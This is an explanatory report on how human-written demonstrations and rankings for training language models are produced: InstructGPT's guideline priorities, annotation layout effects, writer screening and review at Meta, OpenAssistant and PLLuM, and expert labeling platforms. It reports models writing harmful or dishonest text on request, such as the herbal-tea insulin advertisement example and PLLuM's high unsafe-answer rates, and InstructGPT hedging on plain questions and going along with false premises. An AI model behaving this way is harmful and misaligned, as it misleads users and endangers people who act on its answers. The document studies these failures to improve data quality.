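Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, argue that if new annotators need training, the written guidelines must be incomplete. They tested this by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark disease names in medical abstracts that experts had already marked. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missed marks. GPT-4o scored 0.36 with a short prompt and 0.46 with the experts' own guidelines. After a person revised the guidelines to address the model's mistakes, it scored 0.58, still well below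 the 0.8 that the researchers took as the lowest agreement between the original human annotators. For example, it often skipped "tumor", which the experts had marked because the medical vocabulary they followed lists it with cancer.

Some of that gap is surely due to the model's own weakness, and marking disease names is very different from writing answers. But the result fits OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, since someone who had read all the guidelines would still not know what the researchers had told labelers in the chat room.

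### The reversed priorities

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

OpenAI published the guidelines for the final evaluations but not those for writing demonstrations, so the two are easy to confuse. The long excerpt in the paper's appendix, which defines helpful, truthful and harmless, comes from the evaluation guidelines. *InstructGPT* (2022), the project's public code repository, links to the full version of these and to separate guidelines for rating toxic text. We know about the demonstration guidelines from remarks in the paper. OpenAI asked labelers to infer the user's intention, put helpfulness first, and still consider truthfulness and possible harm, using the instructions and their own judgement. It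 also told them to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one doesn't know.

Suppose a user asks for an advertisement saying that a herbal tea cures diabetes, so that customers can stop taking insulin. Consider three possible answers:

- a lively advertisement that makes the claim
- a lively advertisement for the tea that leaves the claim out and explains why
- a one-line refusal

The advertisement with the claim is the best answer under the training order because it does exactly what the user asked, so a labeler who applied the order literally would write it.

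The evaluation guidelines lead to a different answer. Labelers should usually rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. They may make an exception only if the helpful answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject. The exception doesn't apply here, because medical advice is listed as high-stakes and telling diabetics to stop insulin is more than slightly harmful. The advertisement without the claim should rank first, since it is as safe as the refusal and more useful.

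For most prompts the two orders lead to the same response, because the order matters only when the qualities conflict. If the same user wanted a slogan calling the tea the best in town, the exaggeration would be slight and the stakes low, so a labeler could write it under either order.

The literal reading is a worst case, because labelers could use their judgement and some might well have left the claim out. But Ouyang and colleagues confirm the general policy. They say they allowed the model to produce harmful or dishonest answers if a user asked for them, and they call this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. In their tests, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, about as much when the prompt didn't mention the matter, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic text. These results fit an obedient system, but they don't prove that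 the order of priorities was the cause. Any training that makes a model follow instructions better might have the same effect, and OpenAI didn't train a second model with the order reversed.

OpenAI made this choice partly because whether an answer is harmful depends on how it is used. A developer, for example, may want toxic text to train a filter that detects it. Teaching a model to refuse some requests may also lead it to refuse innocent ones, and would have required design decisions that the researchers left for later work. They acknowledged the drawback, writing that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about".

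The quantilizer argument has a bigger problem than a few bad answers in the data. A labeler who writes the tea advertisement hasn't hurt anyone, because the text goes into a dataset and no diabetic reads it, so a decent person could write it in good conscience as part of a paid job. The harm comes later, when the model writes a similar advertisement for someone who publishes it. Copying humans seems safe because ordinary people hardly ever do terrible things, but this is a fact about people whose actions have consequences, and writing a demonstration has almost none for the writer or anyone nearby. Hiring kinder labelers would therefore help less than one might expect.

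Even a few such prompts matter. Suppose one prompt in 200 forces a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelers always choose helpfulness. Their rate of harmful answers is then 0.005. For a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 to guarantee at most one harmful answer in 1,000, that rate would have to be 500 times lower. The rankings used to train the reward model were also training data, so labelers were to put helpfulness first there too. Harmful answers would then tend to score highly, and the quantilizer's bound gives the least protection when they do.

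### When a sensible instruction goes too far

Reversed priorities are a deliberate compromise, but an instruction can also cause trouble when nobody sees anything wrong with it. The most likely example in InstructGPT is the instruction about epistemic humility.

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's size and the pumpkin's material, and finally mentioned that the pumpkin might break, fall over or be obliterated. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. Labelers may therefore have tended to rank hedging answers higher, and the reward model may have learned to favour hedging even on questions with a plain answer.

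This is only a suspicion, and testing it would take a second group of labelers who weren't given the instruction. But it is plausible even if no labeler made a mistake. Preferring the more cautious of two answers when the facts are in doubt is a reasonable rule, and each labeler could have applied it reasonably. The reward model was trained on thousands of such choices, but they didn't show where the rule was meant to stop.

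Another of the paper's examples suggests that instructions can conflict. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that there was no clear answer but that some experts had theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training prompts with a false premise. Under their evaluation guidelines, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is the wrong reply. InstructGPT's reply about socks is very similar to that wrong reply. The reward for humility may also have contributed to it, because an answer that hedges about nonsense looks modest to a hurried reader.

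The researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a group of labelers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. They said these preferences depended on the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that the labelers were doing a paid job. They were also aligning the model to their own preferences, they wrote, because they wrote the guidelines and answered the labelers' questions. They called for more study of how different instructions and interfaces affect what labelers produce.

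### Changing only the layout

One experiment shows that the arrangement of questions on a screen can change labelers' answers. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and asked them whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Everyone read a tutorial with definitions and examples and could reread the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three judgements of each of 3,000 tweets under every layout, about 45,000 in all.

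| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Every tweet for hate speech, then every tweet for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Every tweet for offensive language, then every tweet for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

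Every row used the same tweets, but the share that people labeled as hate speech was a quarter higher in the highest row than in the lowest. In the last two layouts, people gave fewer positive answers to whichever question came second. The researchers suggest that annotators may have been tired by their second pass through up to 50 tweets.

The researchers also compared the majority label for each tweet across layouts. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Different people worked on each layout, which could explain some of the low agreement, since three people can easily disagree with three others about a borderline tweet even when they use the same layout. The shares in the table are better evidence of the layout's effect, because each is based on about 9,000 judgements and the researchers assigned people at random.

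The layout also affected models trained on the labels, though less strongly. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on offensive tweets and on the rest) ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 depending on the training layout. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, which suggests that they hadn't just learned labeling habits specific to one layout.

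The labelers in this study ticked boxes about tweets and had no researcher to ask when in doubt, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to written answers. Opinions are also more sensitive than facts to the form of a question, as Kern and colleagues note from decades of survey research, and hate speech is largely a matter of opinion. The result is most relevant to InstructGPT's rankings. OpenAI's interface asked labelers to score each answer and tick yes or no to questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking the answers. Someone who has just ticked "harmful advice" may well rank that answer lower. If an incidental choice of layout can move labels by several points when the definitions stay fixed, an explicit instruction about which quality to put first could plausibly move them further.

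### Guidelines since InstructGPT

Developers and their suppliers publish few of their guidelines. Contracts with data providers often restrict the preference data too, according to *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the second and third steps of InstructGPT's training.) The public documents do show which priorities people have written down and who is supposed to read them.

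OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) is the first edition of a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI intended researchers and data labelers to use it as guidelines for creating RLHF data. The company had not yet used the document in that form, but parts of it came from guidelines already in use. The announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, lists default behaviours that include expressing uncertainty and being as helpful as possible without overstepping. A labeler working from these would have to balance much the same aims as InstructGPT's labelers did, and could over-reward hedging in the same way.

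OpenAI was already working on ways for models to learn from the Model Spec directly, and its later descriptions of the document concern the model more than the labeler. In an overview of the October 2025 edition, OpenAI says the Model Spec instructs the model to follow a chain of command when goals conflict. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains that this chain includes the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Models should follow it even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

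That is a serious reason for preferring rules to judgement. OpenAI distinguishes following the guidelines from doing what seems best, and where the two differ it wants the guidelines followed. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which it calls a living document that changes as people find cases it doesn't cover. A model could pass every test and still behave badly in a case that nobody had found yet.

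Mercor, which supplies expert labelers to developers, has published templates for its customers. Its *Example RLHF guidelines*, online by April 2025, ask labelers to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". OpenAI used the same order for InstructGPT's training data, and a labeler following it would again prefer the tea advertisement with the false claim. The template also asks labelers to explain any trade-off they made, so a customer who read the explanations could at least find the cases where labelers preferred the more harmful answer.

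Mercor's *Writing great instructions* includes a sample brief for people writing demonstrations. The brief mentions harmlessness as a goal, but its six criteria for an answer are relevance, coherence, informativeness, naturalness, correctness and appropriateness, which means a respectful tone. It doesn't explain when a writer should decline a request. Mercor presents the brief as an example for general chatbots, and a developer with stricter needs would presumably add to it.

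The sample rubric, the list of criteria for grading finished work, sets priorities implicitly through its grading scale. Failing to correct a factual error in the prompt is a "minor error", as is using British spelling instead of American. Mercor suggests, as one simple option, rejecting any task with a major error. Under that rule, an answer that went along with a false premise could pass if it added no serious falsehood of its own. The style guide also mistakenly uses the same two sentences about managing stress as both its good and bad examples of clear language.

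Any writer would notice that mistake and ask about it, but a subtler one could spread widely because people reuse guidelines. Mercor offers customers ready-made guidelines, style guides and rubrics to adapt, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* releases the February 2025 edition into the public domain so that other developers can build on it. Lambert (2023) based the guidelines in *Comparison Labeling Instructions* partly on the ones OpenAI had published for evaluating InstructGPT. He asks labelers to choose the more helpful of two answers, meaning the one they personally find more useful, and doesn't ask them to weigh truthfulness or harmlessness separately. His version therefore drops the priority on truthfulness and harmlessness that distinguished OpenAI's evaluation guidelines from its training guidelines.

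### Does it help if everyone follows the same rules?

The case for guidelines is strong. Without them, one writer gives medical advice freely, another refuses to discuss medicine at all, and a third makes jokes. A model trained on all three unpredictably behaves like one or another of them. Guidelines remove much of this variation, which matters a good deal because predictability is the main thing a human contributes to a quantilizer. Guidelines can also contain more knowledge than any single writer has. A contractor who doesn't know that a medicine is dangerous for children can still follow a rule about it.

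However, guidelines replace the writer's judgement with the developer's, so everyone who follows them shares any mistake they contain. A model trained only to imitate writers also reproduces their individual errors, rather than averaging them out. If one of forty writers always gives a dangerous answer to some question, a faithful copy of the group gives that answer about one time in forty. Individual errors cancel only when something compares the answers and favours the common ones, as the ranking step did in InstructGPT.

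Suppose prompts come in 100 equally common kinds. Without guidelines, each writer gives a harmful answer one time in ten on every kind of prompt, and the writers' errors are independent. With guidelines, all writers follow them exactly, which produces harmful answers on ten kinds of prompt and none on the other 90. Overall, 10 per cent of the demonstrations are harmful in both cases.

Now add reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. Without guidelines, most labelers recognize a harmful answer when they see one, because nine in ten would have written something better. Say the reward model scores it 2β lower than a good answer. The optimal policy multiplies its weight by $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, so its probability falls from 10 per cent to

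$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.135}{0.1 \times 0.135 + 0.9} \approx 1.5\%$$

When there are guidelines, the labelers who rank the answers follow the same document as the writers. On the ten kinds of prompt that the document gets wrong, every demonstration is harmful, and harmful answers also earn the highest reward. Training therefore has no harmless answers to reinforce on those prompts, and would not reward them if it did, so the overall rate of harmful answers stays at 10 per cent.

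| | Harmful answers after imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines, each writer wrong one time in ten | 10% | 1.5% |
| Guidelines wrong about ten kinds of prompt in 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Guidelines wrong about one kind in 100 | 1% | 1% |

The last row shows why developers use guidelines anyway. The people who write guidelines have more time to think about a hard case than a contractor with a queue of tasks. Guidelines that are wrong about only 1% of the kinds of prompts lead to fewer errors than independent writers make, even after rankings have removed most of those writers' errors. In this example, guidelines do better whenever they are wrong about less than 1.5% of the kinds of prompts. The real figures are unknown, and the true difference is probably smaller than in the table because labelers don't follow guidelines perfectly and their errors aren't independent.

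A shared error is also easier to repair once someone finds it. Mercor advises customers to number each version of their guidelines and record which version applied to each task. A developer who discovers that version 2.1 was wrong about insulin can then pull out every demonstration written under it, but would have to find the mistakes of forty independent writers one at a time.

An error in the guidelines is hard to find. OpenAI had screened its labelers for agreement with the researchers who wrote the guidelines, and a second reviewer who grades against the same document will pass an answer that repeats its mistake. Writers who know the subject better than the researchers and are willing to argue are the most likely to notice, but InstructGPT's screening test did not check for either quality.

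## How have later developers selected and audited their writers?

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labelers with a short test and described no systematic review of their demonstrations. Later projects recruited different kinds of people, and two of those projects had a reviewer read everything their writers produced.

*Llama 2* (2023) is Meta's report on language models that anyone can download. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset written mostly by volunteers. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data for a set of Polish models funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. It also summarizes two smaller datasets from 2023: Dolly, from the software company Databricks, and LIMA, which researchers built to test how few examples a model needs.

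| Project | Who wrote the answers | How they got in | How the project checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Contractors from several vendors | Four tests of language, judgement and writing | Content managers approved, edited or rejected them |
| Dolly (2023) | Databricks employees | They already worked there | Written guidelines, later published with the data |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | More than 13,500 volunteers | They joined through a website | Other volunteers rated them, and moderators read the flagged ones |
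| LIMA (2023) | Users of online forums, plus some examples written by hand | Nobody screened the forum users | The researchers picked the texts |
| PLLuM (2025) | Over 50 graduates on employment contracts | A relevant degree, then four weeks' training | A senior annotator reviewed them all |

### Meta's four tests

Candidates to write for Llama 2 first took a 50-minute timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Those who passed answered 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two writing tasks. They had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 per cent of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing. The third test had 31 questions on grading and ranking, and candidates had to match the answers of Meta's team on more than 26. Finally, candidates chose at least six prompts from a list of 18 and wrote answers to them. Meta marked each answer by hand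 and required an average above 4.

This test of agreement was stricter than OpenAI's. A candidate whose true rate of agreement with the team was 75 per cent, roughly OpenAI's cutoff, would match the team on 27 or more of 31 questions only about 8 per cent of the time. A candidate with a true rate of 90 per cent would do so about 81 per cent of the time. Meta could therefore be fairly sure that its writers shared its taste, but it had the same reason as OpenAI to worry about errors that everyone shared.

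The writing sample was still tiny, with a minimum of eight full answers per candidate across the two tests. Even if all eight were harmless, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the candidate's rate of harmful answers would be 31 per cent. Candidates also picked their own prompts for the last test, so they could avoid the ones they found difficult. As with OpenAI's test, a candidate could earn a good average despite one terrible answer.

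The content managers who reviewed the finished work probably mattered more. They approved an answer if it fitted the preceding dialogue, followed the prompt's instructions, had no writing errors and avoided four kinds of content, such as text that enables crime or dangerous behaviour. They could fix small problems themselves, so some demonstrations had two authors. They sent answers that needed major changes back with feedback. Meta had asked the writers to be truthful, but factual accuracy was not a condition for approval, so a reviewer could follow the list exactly and still approve an answer with an error such as a wrong tax rate.

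Meta also told its writers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, whereas OpenAI had told its InstructGPT writers to put helpfulness first. A Llama 2 writer who followed Meta's instructions would have left the false claim out of the tea advertisement.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. It had set aside millions of examples from other sources because many lacked variety and quality, and *Llama 2* reports notably better results from the smaller set. But Meta had begun fine-tuning with public instruction data, so the SFT model also learned from people who never took Meta's tests for writers.

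Meta also found that using different vendors and platforms could lead to markedly different model performance. The report gives no reason for this, but it suggests that vetted contractors may not be equally dependable across recruiters. When Meta compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the SFT model, it was surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. The model may have been good or the writers mediocre, and we can't tell which from this comparison. The comparison was also a check on quality, and it was far too small to establish a very low rate of harm.

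### Volunteers, forum users and graduates

OpenAssistant let people start writing and relied on other volunteers to catch bad work. Volunteers labeled one another's messages as spam or as breaches of the guidelines, such as hate speech, and rated their quality on a five-point scale. The system automatically deleted messages that several people had marked as spam, and moderators reviewed those labeled as breaches. Moderators also had a page called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they had received, and they could delete everything a user had written.

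The average volunteer contributed about 11 messages, too few to learn much about anybody, but Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of very active users wrote a significant share of the dataset. People who write more have more weight in the quantilizer's bound, so a project with 13,500 contributors can depend heavily on the habits of a few dozen people whom nobody chose for that role.

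The volunteers also earned points towards public leaderboards. Much of the reward for an answer came later, and only if other users ranked it highly. This encourages effort and discourages spam, but it also rewards people for writing what other users like, including errors those users find convincing.

LIMA gathered about 1,000 examples, many from online question-and-answer forums, by judging the texts rather than choosing writers. The forum users had one advantage over paid labelers, because they were answering real people who might act on the advice. But a researcher reading a forum answer can't question its author or look at the rest of the author's work.

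Dolly's 15,000 examples followed InstructGPT's guidelines, according to Pęzik and colleagues. Databricks published the examples with its own annotation guidelines, so anyone can audit the examples, which is impossible for Llama 2's demonstrations. OpenAssistant's messages are public too, including a separate collection of those it filtered out as spam.

PLLuM's procedure was the most thorough of the five. Its annotators were employees with at least a bachelor's or master's degree. Most had studied linguistics or another humanities subject, and those who wrote technical examples had studied computer science. They trained for four weeks, compared with a few hours of tests for Llama 2's writers. PLLuM's annotators also met every week to discuss old and new tasks, and worked from guidelines that the project kept adjusting. Senior annotators, all with doctorates, reviewed every example and gave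 feedback.

### What developers have stopped publishing

Llama 2's tests are unusual mainly because Meta published them. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) up to August 2025. He graded how fully each set of documents answered ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account).

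Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama had good information, and later documents for these models had substantially less or none. Chalkidis found nothing further on hiring and preparation from OpenAI after InstructGPT, including for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nothing from Meta for Llama 3 or 4. He also found nothing for any version of Gemma or Qwen. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for certain Gemini data projects and follows an industry standard on sourcing such work. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it uses data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. It listed the workers' tasks, such as choosing between model outputs and looking for safety weaknesses, but gave no entrance requirements.

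Anthropic's early screening of labelers differed from the screening for InstructGPT. In Anthropic's 2022 work, which preceded the first Claude, most of the people who compared model answers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Anthropic kept the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of quality, hoping to benefit from the variety of their opinions.

One person assigned the grades, although it takes little judgement to see that an answer is missing. Chalkidis considers commercial secrecy a possible reason for the decline, but he thinks other reasons matter more: companies now write mostly about new capabilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and increasingly train on text that models wrote. He adds that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic documents in his survey don't explain whether or how the companies used data from human annotators.

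Developers may well screen writers better than they did in 2022, and the fact that they don't publish the details isn't evidence of carelessness. But for most current models, outsiders don't know who the writers were or what they had to do to be hired, which makes it hard for them to rely on the safety argument.

Academic datasets have a milder version of the same problem. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, found sparse and inconsistent reporting on annotators' backgrounds and perspectives in recent dataset papers from major conferences. Many conferences encourage or require authors to fill out a form about their data, but the forms rely largely on yes-or-no and open-ended questions, and reviewers often lack the time or guidance to judge the answers.

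### Getting into the expert platforms

Vendors have moved towards people with professional qualifications. bianet, a news site based in Istanbul, reports that platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and Micro1 supplied AI developers with programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists in 2026. These workers write prompts, write or correct answers, and grade models' outputs, so demonstration writing is only part of their work.

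Bianet reports that they all enter through a video interview with an AI avatar. The software analyses the technical depth of an applicant's answers and counts words per minute and fillers such as "um" and "like". Its makers also intend it to judge how logically someone thinks from their cadence, enunciation and pacing. Depth of discussion is relevant to writing about a subject, but smooth speech seems much less relevant, since an applicant who hesitates in a second language may write excellent answers.

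On Reddit, applicants with doctorates and AI work experience complain that the platforms reject them for no reason they can see. The complaints show that credentials alone aren't enough to be accepted. They don't show that the interview is a bad test, because rejected people are more likely to post than successful ones, and a platform may have no open project in an applicant's field.

Mercor publicly claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants. Even if that figure is accurate, we can learn very little from it about the people who pass.

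A low acceptance rate does not show that a platform has screened out careless writers. Suppose 10,000 people apply, one in five of them is careless, and the platform accepts 200, or 2 per cent. If it chose at random, about 40 of the 200 would be careless. If careful applicants were twice as likely to be accepted as careless ones, about 22 would be careless, and if they were ten times as likely, about 5 would be.

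| How much likelier careful applicants are to pass | Accepted | Careless people among them |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 200 | 40 |
| Twice as likely | 200 | 22 |
| Ten times as likely | 200 | 5 |

A platform that accepted half of all applicants, using a test as good as the one in the last row, would end up with the same small share of careless people, about 2.4 per cent. The result depends on how much better careful people do on the test than careless people, and an acceptance rate doesn't measure that. The acceptance rate depends mostly on how many people apply and how many the platform needs.

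InstructGPT's researchers, who wrote the instructions and shared a chat room with their labelers, could partly make up for a weak test by talking to them for months. That may be harder on a large platform. One anonymous contractor told bianet that her team leaders rarely responded when people asked about changing guidelines, and that some had put "No DMs!" on their profiles. This is only one person's account of one project.

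### What expertise adds

An expert can recognize a mistake that a fluent generalist would copy. PLLuM's linguists gave the example of formal Polish emails, where the line after the greeting should start with a lower-case letter if the greeting ends in a comma, and no comma should come between the closing phrase and the name. Real Polish emails often break these rules, so a model trained on many of them does too. Models trained mostly on English also tend to open with a literal translation of "I hope this email finds you well", which sounds odd in Polish. The project used fewer than 100 carefully written examples to correct how its own models write emails.

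The same applies to subjects where mistakes do harm. A pharmacist writing about drug doses is less likely than a non-expert to get a dose wrong, and more likely to object if the guidelines contain an error. Hiring such experts addresses the biggest gap in InstructGPT's screening, which did not test anyone's knowledge of a subject.

A degree doesn't show how carefully someone works on the fortieth task of the day, or whether they admit ignorance when a prompt is outside their field. Experts' work is also harder to check. A reviewer who knows less than the writer will catch bad grammar but may miss a subtle error in contract law, so a developer who hires experts to write also needs experts to review.

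PLLuM's safety results show that a project can do much right and still end up with an unsafe base. Pęzik and colleagues tested models at each stage of training with 18,656 harmful prompts and used Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, to judge the answers. The four models gave unsafe answers to between 73 and 80 per cent of the prompts before instruction training, and to between 71 and 79 per cent afterwards. The rate fell to about 1 per cent only after the project trained the models further on more than 40,000 annotated examples of better and worse answers, with an emphasis on safety.

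The model probably complies with most harmful requests because its writers rarely showed it how to refuse one. PLLuM's guidelines required writers to avoid crime, drugs and violence when they made up writing tasks. Only about 3 per cent of the hand-written examples were adversarial, and many of those dealt with traps such as ambiguous requests or false premises. The result isn't enough to judge the writers, who may have responded impeccably to every prompt they saw and wrote only about half of the training set. The rest came from existing datasets and other models. But the careful hiring and review process still produced a poor anchor, because a quantilizer built on such a model has almost no protection on harmful requests.

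### Planted test items

In OpenAI's first summarization project, Scale AI used planted items, which are tasks whose answers the auditor already knows. They are cheap, and auditors can keep using them to check labelers after the entrance test, provided that labelers can't tell which items are planted.

Planted items, like a short hiring test, are good at finding people who are often wrong. A labeler who gets one item in five wrong has about an 11 per cent chance of getting all ten planted items right, and almost no chance of getting all 50 right. But 50 planted items would almost certainly miss a labeler who does something harmful once in 10,000 answers.

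Planted items suit multiple-choice work much better than writing, because an auditor can't look up the right answer to "write a story about a wise frog" and somebody has to read the story. In a project that collects demonstrations, planted items are more useful for testing the reviewers. An auditor can put 100 flawed answers into the review queue and count how many the reviewers reject. If they catch 80, their true catch rate on flaws of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. However, an auditor can only plant flaws that somebody has already thought of.

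### Second review

Reading the work is the most direct check, and its value depends on how much the reviewers read and how much they catch. If a share $b$ of the answers is bad, reviewers read a random share $r$ and they catch a share $c$ of the bad ones they read, then the share of the original answers that is still bad afterwards is

$$b\,(1 - rc)$$

Suppose 5 per cent of the answers are bad, and reviewers read 20 per cent of all answers and catch 80 per cent of the bad ones they read. They remove 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.8 per cent of all answers. Another 4.2 per cent are bad and remain, mostly because no reviewer read them.

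| Review | Bad answers left, as a share of the original set |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One reviewer reads 20% | 4.2% |
| One reviewer reads everything | 1% |
| Two independent reviewers read everything | 0.2% |

For Llama 2 and PLLuM, as in the third row, someone read everything the writers produced, but neither report gives the share of errors the reviewers caught. The last row assumes that the two reviewers miss different errors. If all the errors the first reviewer misses come from mistakes in the guidelines that both follow, the figure stays at 1 per cent however many reviewers read the answers.

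A 4.2 per cent rate of bad answers would mean about 550 in a set the size of InstructGPT's, which had about 13,000 demonstrations. Even a small share of the examples can affect a model, since PLLuM changed its models' email style with fewer than 100. If a fifth of the 550 bad answers contained the same mistake, there would be more examples of it than PLLuM used. Punctuation in emails is probably easier to teach than most things, so the mistake might not be learned as easily, but the possibility is a reason for caution.

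Reading a sample works much better when the bad answers come from a few writers. Suppose 40 people write 320 answers each, and four of them write badly half the time while the others never do. Overall, 5 per cent of the answers are bad, as before. A reviewer who reads 64 answers by each writer will reject about 26 from each of the four and none from anybody else. The developer can then throw out everything those four wrote and be left with no bad answers. If the same number of bad answers were spread evenly, the reviewer would reject two or three from each writer, and nobody would stand out. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find careless writers, but it misses most of the occasional mistakes that careful writers make.

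Those occasional mistakes matter to the safety argument because a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 may need writers who do harm only once in 100,000 answers. If all the bad answers in the example were harmful, getting from 5 per cent to below that rate would take six independent reviews of every answer, each catching 80 per cent of the remaining bad ones. Most bad answers are only clumsy or incomplete, so the starting rate of harm would be much lower in practice. But six reviewers who don't tend to miss the same errors would be hard to find.

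### Agreement rates

An auditor can also give the same item to two people and see how often they agree. OpenAI relied on this heavily for rankings. Pęzik and colleagues decided against it for PLLuM because agreement scores suit tasks with a definite answer, which most of their tasks lacked. Two people who each write a good email to a landlord about a broken boiler will produce different emails, so low agreement wouldn't indicate a problem. High agreement might mean that both had copied the same template.

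PLLuM put its effort into training, weekly meetings and full review instead. That seems right for the writing, but measuring agreement can still help to check the reviewers. Two reviewers who read the same email should usually agree on whether it is good enough to use. When they don't, one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear.

The raw agreement rate between reviewers is misleading when nearly everything passes. Suppose two reviewers each reject 5 per cent of answers at random. They will agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), almost always because both approved. Two reviewers who approve everything without reading it will agree 100 per cent of the time. An auditor therefore has to correct for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does, or look only at the answers that at least one reviewer rejected.

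### Grading by models

A language model can read every demonstration at little cost. According to Chalkidis, Meta wrote in its Llama 4 documentation that it had developed classifiers based on language models to select high-quality prompts and responses. Winata and colleagues use a model for a related task, grading papers about datasets against a detailed rubric, but they don't intend it to replace expert judgement.

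Even a mediocre grader can make human review more efficient. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of answers were bad. If a model flags half of those and mistakenly flags a tenth of the good answers, it flags 12 per cent of all answers, and about one in five of those is bad. If human reviewers read only the flagged answers and catch 80 per cent of the bad ones, the share of bad answers falls to 3 per cent. Reviewing a random 20 per cent of answers took more reading and left 4.2 per cent bad.

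This calculation assumes that reviewers spot the flaws the model flags as reliably as they spot any others. It also leaves out the half of the bad answers that the model missed, which no human now reads. If the model misses them because they are fluent and confidently wrong, the review removes the obvious failures and keeps the answers that a reward model is most likely to favour. A developer can reduce that risk by having people read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

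The risk is greatest when the grader and the writer have the same weaknesses. PLLuM used Mixtral 8x22B both to generate and to validate the answers in one batch of its machine-written examples. This check can catch garbled or misformatted answers, but if the model has learned something false, it will probably write the falsehood and then approve it.

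## What do time limits, pay and insecure work do to the quality of demonstrations?

A careful writer may still hand in poor work if the job allows too little time or rewards the wrong thing. There is a good deal of evidence that workers on recent projects were rushed, though much of it concerns people who rated answers rather than wrote them. There is almost no such evidence for the labelers who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations.

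### What InstructGPT's labelers reported

Ouyang and colleagues published a screenshot of the page where labelers rated answers, which includes a counter reading "Total time: 05:39". The interface therefore tracked time, but this could have been to calculate wages or to enforce a limit. The paper's account of its methods and labelers gives neither a time limit nor a rate of pay. The demonstrations were short, with a median of 39 tokens even for customers' prompts, but that isn't a sign of haste. OpenAI built many of the other prompts from templates with worked examples, where the right answer might be one word, such as "Positive".

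The voluntary survey in which all 19 respondents called the instructions clear also asked about the job itself. These are the numbers of people who gave each answer, worked out from the published percentages:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
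| I'm glad I did it | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The labelers who answered OpenAI's survey were happy, and 17 of them called their pay fair, but about 21 of the 40 labelers didn't answer. If all of those 21 had felt underpaid, only 43 per cent of the labelers would have considered the pay fair. That is unlikely, but people who dislike a job have less reason to fill in a voluntary form about it, and anyone who had already left may never have received one. The survey was anonymous, but OpenAI sent it out together with questions about age, gender and nationality. Several nationalities, including Uruguayan and Zimbabwean, had only one respondent, and someone who could be identified that way might hesitate to complain to the company that paid them.

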